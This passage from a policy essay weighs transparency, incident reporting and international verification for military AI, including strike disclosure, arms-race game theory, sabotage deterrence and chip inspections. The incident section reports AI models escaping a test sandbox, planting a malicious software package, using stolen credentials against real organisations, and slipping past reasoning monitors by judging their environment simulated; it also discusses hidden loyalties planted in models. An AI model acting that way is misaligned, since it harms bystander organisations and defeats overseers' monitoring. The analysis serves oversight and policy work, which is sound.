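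The paper also argues that publishing how companies train their models would make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in one, such as an instruction to obey a particular leader in a crisis. This applies even more strongly to armed forces, because a hidden loyalty matters more in a model that will control weapons. It would be reasonable to open up research on the general models that civilians and soldiers share, and to use something like filtered transparency for what the military adds. Cleared inspectors would see the additions, and the public would get edited reports. The inspectors would have to confirm that the additions had not introduced a hidden loyalty.

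### Publishing serious incidents

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could report a serious incident quickly without revealing everything about it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then began searching its own records on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified its testing partner and contacted the victims on 27 July, and published its report on 30 July.

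The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Through it, the model obtained a security company's credentials, which it used to get further into that company's systems.

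The report explained the methods in general terms but did not name the victims. Anthropic promised to release one lightly edited record of a model's actions and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. They learned of them because OpenAI had published its own incident, which prompted Anthropic to look. This is good evidence that incident reports can help people other than the attacker.

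Publishing quickly also led to mistakes. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that judgement after finding that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to confidential information for METR's own investigation.

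The September report also disclosed a weakness in Anthropic's defences. Monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Disclosing this was less risky because Anthropic found that other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A military could similarly check whether another defence already covers a flaw before publishing it.

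Testers elsewhere can also use the lessons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises them to tell a model that it should not access the internet, instead of saying that it can't. This advice is of almost no use to an attacker.

However, Anthropic chose what to publish and had a commercial interest in how the incidents looked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided a partial check when it reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5 on 4 August.

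Military reports would need different rules for deliberate operations, because warning the target of a cyberattack would defeat its purpose. The victims in Anthropic's case were bystanders who needed a warning. If a military's AI accidentally attacked a hospital's computers during a test, the reasons for telling the hospital and the public would be as strong as they were for Anthropic.

### A worked example: the first day of strikes in Iran

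During the war, the US military published a lot about the first day of strikes. That day, US Central Command (CENTCOM) issued a press release that listed types of target and announced the first combat use of its one-way attack drones. The next day it released a list of weapons but left out some "special capabilities", according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Admiral Cooper later confirmed that AI tools were speeding up the work and said that people would always make the final decisions, RTÉ reported.

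Officials were much less open about how well the AI performed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's wartime performance with Al-Monitor (2026). On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the Minab school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Iran would have learned very little from a yes or no answer.

The table suggests what the military could have released and when.

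| Release | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Number and types of targets, what AI was used for, who had to approve strikes, and credible reports of civilian deaths | Iran could see where the missiles had landed, and Maven's general workings were already public |
| After a delay | Responsibility for the school strike (about a week), then its causes, the number of AI suggestions people rejected and typical checking times (about 90 days) | Investigators need time, and details of the headquarters' pace could help Iran during the campaign |
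| Only to cleared overseers | Records of disputed strikes, error rates by weather and target type, damage assessments and special capabilities | Overseers need them to check the public account, but they would show Iran what the US can't see or destroy |
| Never | Model weights, informants' identities and targets not yet struck | They would help an enemy a great deal and add almost nothing to public debate |

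Damage assessments should go to cleared overseers, not the public, even though Iran can inspect its own buildings. If a missile store survived a strike but the United States announced that it had been destroyed, Iran would know it could keep using the store.

The number of rejected suggestions would give the public some idea of how carefully people had checked the AI. If Maven had suggested 1,500 targets and people had rejected 500, the checking would at least have changed the outcome. If they had rejected only five out of 1,005, either the suggestions were excellent or hardly anyone was checking, and overseers could use the records to find out which.

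A week would have been enough to establish basic responsibility for the strike. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. Months later, military leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence. Allowing ninety days to explain the causes is a judgement about how long a first account should take. Later findings could correct that account, as Anthropic's did.

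Lawmakers were still demanding the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Leaks had provided some information, but they differed in emphasis. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*), while Bloomberg's sources later said Maven had recommended the site.

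Withholding the findings did not keep them from rivals. By September, CCTV was telling Chinese viewers that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated images, faulty intelligence and too much reliance on AI. It also reported that an American analyst had noticed the site's change of use in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. China could therefore learn about the U.S. military's weaknesses from the news, but American voters still had no official account to check the leaks against.

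The release dates should be fixed before a war begins, because officials who have just made a serious mistake have a reason to call the evidence sensitive. Officials could still ask for more time if, for instance, engineers had not yet repaired a flaw. They would have to give a cleared committee a written reason and a new date, and publicly disclose the request.

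## What would rival states need to see of each other's AI work?

To judge how close a government was to a breakthrough, a rival would need to know how much computing power that government had and whether its AI had started doing AI research without people. If the government published only its average error rates and its rules for air strikes, the rival could not judge this. The rival would also want some assurance that people still controlled the government's most destructive weapons. Inspectors could check the computing power fairly well, but nobody has a reliable way to check the rest. The agreements that the United States and China have announced so far require them to reveal very little.

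### How secrecy leads to races and wars

A government that can't see how far its rival has got may race, strike early or bluff. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and some American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The United States sped up its own missile programmes. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. This ended the scare, but the arms race continued, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

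Saddam Hussein got rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s but bluffed to keep Iran unsure whether he still had them. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the American government did not believe their findings, and an American-led coalition invaded the following March.

When one state arms to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up worse off than if neither had armed. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The table gives invented scores for two states, A and B, that are deciding whether to race for military AI, with A's score listed first.

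| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing, since racing is expensive and dangerous. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. If p is the chance that B is holding back, A can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. If A thinks the odds are even, it races, although B might have been willing to hold back too.

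Suppose inspectors now visit B and find nothing. If they always clear an honest state but miss half of all secret projects, their report raises p from one half to two thirds, the point at which A has no reason to prefer either choice. If they catch more than half, A should hold back, so the inspections don't have to be perfect.

The same report would not help if A expected to dominate B by racing alone, and so valued that outcome at 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be A's best choice whatever B did. Inspections could still deter A by exposing a secret project. If B discovered the project and joined the race, A would get 2 instead of 5. With a probability q of discovery, A could expect 5 − 3q from cheating, which is less than the 4 it would get from complying if q is above one third. Inspections would deter A only if B could find out early enough to catch up.

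Reliable information about a rival's AI work can cause a war. A government might wait while it believes a rival has a 20 percent chance of dominating it, then attack when it learns the chance is 60 percent. A weak state may be safe only because its enemies overestimate it. Both the leading state and those behind it therefore have reason to hide how capable they are.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to stop either side from trying to dominate. The proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads Meta's AI work.

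Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would first spy on it, and might then use hackers or bribed insiders to secretly corrupt the training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, use missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fear of such attacks would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

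*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this may happen by default, and cites three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The Stuxnet worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them, and North Korea built its bomb anyway. In 1943 and 1944 the Allies attacked Germany's supply of heavy water from Norway, after Germany had essentially given up on building a bomb. Sabotage may therefore only delay a programme, and governments may use it against a danger they have misjudged.

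MAIM can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's project, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Suppose a state has 20 secret AI projects, only one of them a bid for dominance, and a rival's spies classify each project correctly nine times out of ten. On average, they would mistake about two harmless projects for dangerous ones, and they would have a one in ten chance of missing the bid for dominance. Either mistake could be disastrous if the rival's policy is to attack dangerous projects.

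In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, makes further objections. States would struggle to agree on a red line, or to tell when a rival had crossed it. An atomic test is unmistakable, but a company may improve its AI in hundreds of steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop progress for long. A state that expected its attack to fail would have trouble making the threat believable. Governments might also change their minds quickly about whether to strike, because the stakes would be enormous and the facts uncertain.

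Better security could make MAIM more dangerous, because the precautions that protect a company's model weights from thieves also keep out saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Deterrence of that kind would be very unstable among nuclear powers. Poor security is risky too, because a spy who can watch a training run may also be able to copy the model.

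In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so governments should make those threats more predictable. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several ways to do this, including building large data centres far from cities and stating in advance which actions would provoke which responses. It relies on espionage for observation, along with AI systems that could inspect a rival's site and report only whether it complied.

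Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that states would be likely to resort to sabotage. MIRI also credits the proposal with recognising that states can't be expected to do nothing. But the likelihood of sabotage doesn't make it an effective deterrent, and better espionage would not settle where the red line should be. The strongest part of the proposal is inspection, which would be useful even if nobody threatened sabotage.

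### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can check hardware much more easily than software.

| What they would check | How they could check it | How a state could evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Satellite images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Spread the work over small sites or hide it underground |
| Advanced chips | Manufacturers' records, serial numbers and counts on site | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
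| Energy use | Electricity meters and heat measurements | Disguise training as ordinary work for customers |
| Declared training runs | Rerunning randomly chosen parts | Train another model at an undeclared site |
| Algorithms | Reading code and interviewing staff | Keep the important code elsewhere |
| A weapon's autonomy | Watching tests and reading its software | Change the software after the inspectors leave |

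A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in recent years, would draw about 140 megawatts, including the rest of the servers, or about as much as 100,000 American homes. Its substation and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites, but the images would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare factory records with the number of chips they found. This would become harder if China made more of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to build up its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories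 as well as records from American companies and their suppliers.

To check a declared training run, inspectors would need the developer to save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. They could then start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training, and check whether the result matched the next copy. If the developer divided a run into 1,000 stretches and faked 50 of them, inspectors who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake, using only 6 percent of the original computing power. This method would not detect runs the developer had not declared.

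The autonomy of a weapon is much harder to check. Two drones with the same hardware may differ only in a software setting that determines whether a pilot must approve each target or the drone chooses targets by itself. An army could change that setting the day after an inspector watched an honest demonstration. Even proof that a person had approved every strike would not show that the person had checked anything, as the testimony from Gaza suggests.

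### A comparison with nuclear inspections

The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and gave every missile its own identifying number. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The hosts covered the warheads first, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

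AI inspections would need an equivalent of those covers, so that inspectors could check for forbidden work without learning commercial or military secrets. One option would be to repeat parts of a training run on a sealed computer that both governments had examined, and release only whether the results matched the original run. Engineers would have to persuade both sides that nobody had tampered with the computer.

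The comparison with New START also shows why an AI agreement should count chips rather than models. Unlike a missile, a single hidden copy of a model could be duplicated and run on every chip a state had. Inspectors would also need meters and cameras that worked all the time, because a large training run could finish in weeks, between two visits, whereas adding hundreds of warheads to missiles would take months.

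New START depended on political relations as well as good verification methods. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. China has never accepted foreign inspections of its nuclear weapons, so an AI agreement would require it to allow something it has refused for its existing arsenal.

### Proposals for AI agreements

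The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit well below what companies already use for frontier models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

The two limits reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s running at about 40 percent of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for training a large model. A state that secretly linked 100 such clusters might reach that total in under three weeks, if the connections were fast enough. Inspectors would therefore have to look for many small purchases as well as large sites.

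Better algorithms would weaken the treaty over time. If software progress continued to have the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, then after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what had originally taken 64 times as many. The draft partly addresses this by restricting research into more efficient training, but research is much harder to monitor than chips because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it.

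Another approach would build monitoring into the chips. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. More ambitious designs would have the chip record or limit what it computes. The weakness is that the buyer has to trust the seller. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials would probably not trust an American chip with new monitoring functions unless Chinese engineers had helped design and test it.

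The openness in the "AI 2040" plan could reveal algorithms that satellites and chip counts would miss, but the plan assumes the two governments have already agreed to slow down. A more modest agreement could start with a list of large computing sites, which each side could check against its own satellite images. If the images didn't show a listed site, or showed an obvious one that wasn't listed, the governments would at least have something specific to discuss.

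### Where diplomacy stands

Current diplomacy is mostly about principles and emergency contacts. None of the processes below includes inspections.

| Process | What states have agreed | What they must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Voluntary principles for responsible military AI | "Appropriate information", which each state chooses |
| REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026 | Voluntary principles | Nothing |
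| UN conference in Geneva, November 2026 | To start drafting rules on autonomous weapons | Nothing so far |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | To set up direct contact about AI incidents | Possibly serious incidents, but neither side has published a threshold |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | To keep people involved in major military actions | Nothing announced |

China and Russia have not endorsed the US-led declaration, so it gives the United States no information about the rivals it worries about most. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the Netherlands in 2023. China supported the first summit's call to action but not the more detailed document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that summit's declaration, and the United States and China were not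 among them.

The Geneva talks have wider support. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A UN resolution on autonomous weapons won the votes of 163 countries on 29 October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028.

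The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block what a large majority wants. On 21 November they agreed that experts should spend two years developing rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to American and Russian opposition.

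Even a binding treaty might not let states see much of each other's AI work. International law already requires many governments to check whether new weapons are lawful, but they do the checking themselves and don't have to publish the results. A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same approach. It could still set a common standard that investigators could use to judge a state after an illegal strike.

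The United States and China have made more progress on warning each other about accidents. They agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI safety and held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but gave few details.

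The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's model escaped from a test, as several did in 2026, and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for the start of a cyberattack. An immediate warning from Washington would give them another explanation, along with technical details they could check. The warning would be less useful without those details, because a government that was attacking would also claim it was an accident.

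Much depends on who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found neither explained in the two governments' public statements. Existing contacts between the two countries have failed before. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

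The talks may give each side some insight into the other's AI work. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks could help Washington understand China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would reveal less than exchanging results, but it would show each side which dangers the other was looking for. Economic officials have conducted the talks so far, and they may know little about their own armed forces' secret AI.

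After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He described the agreement ambiguously, saying that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first statement would rule out the automatic defences that warships have used against missiles for decades. The second would allow them, and perhaps also allow a drone to choose an individual target during an operation a person had approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Agreeing on what counts as a major action would be a first step, because otherwise neither government could tell whether the other had broken its promise.
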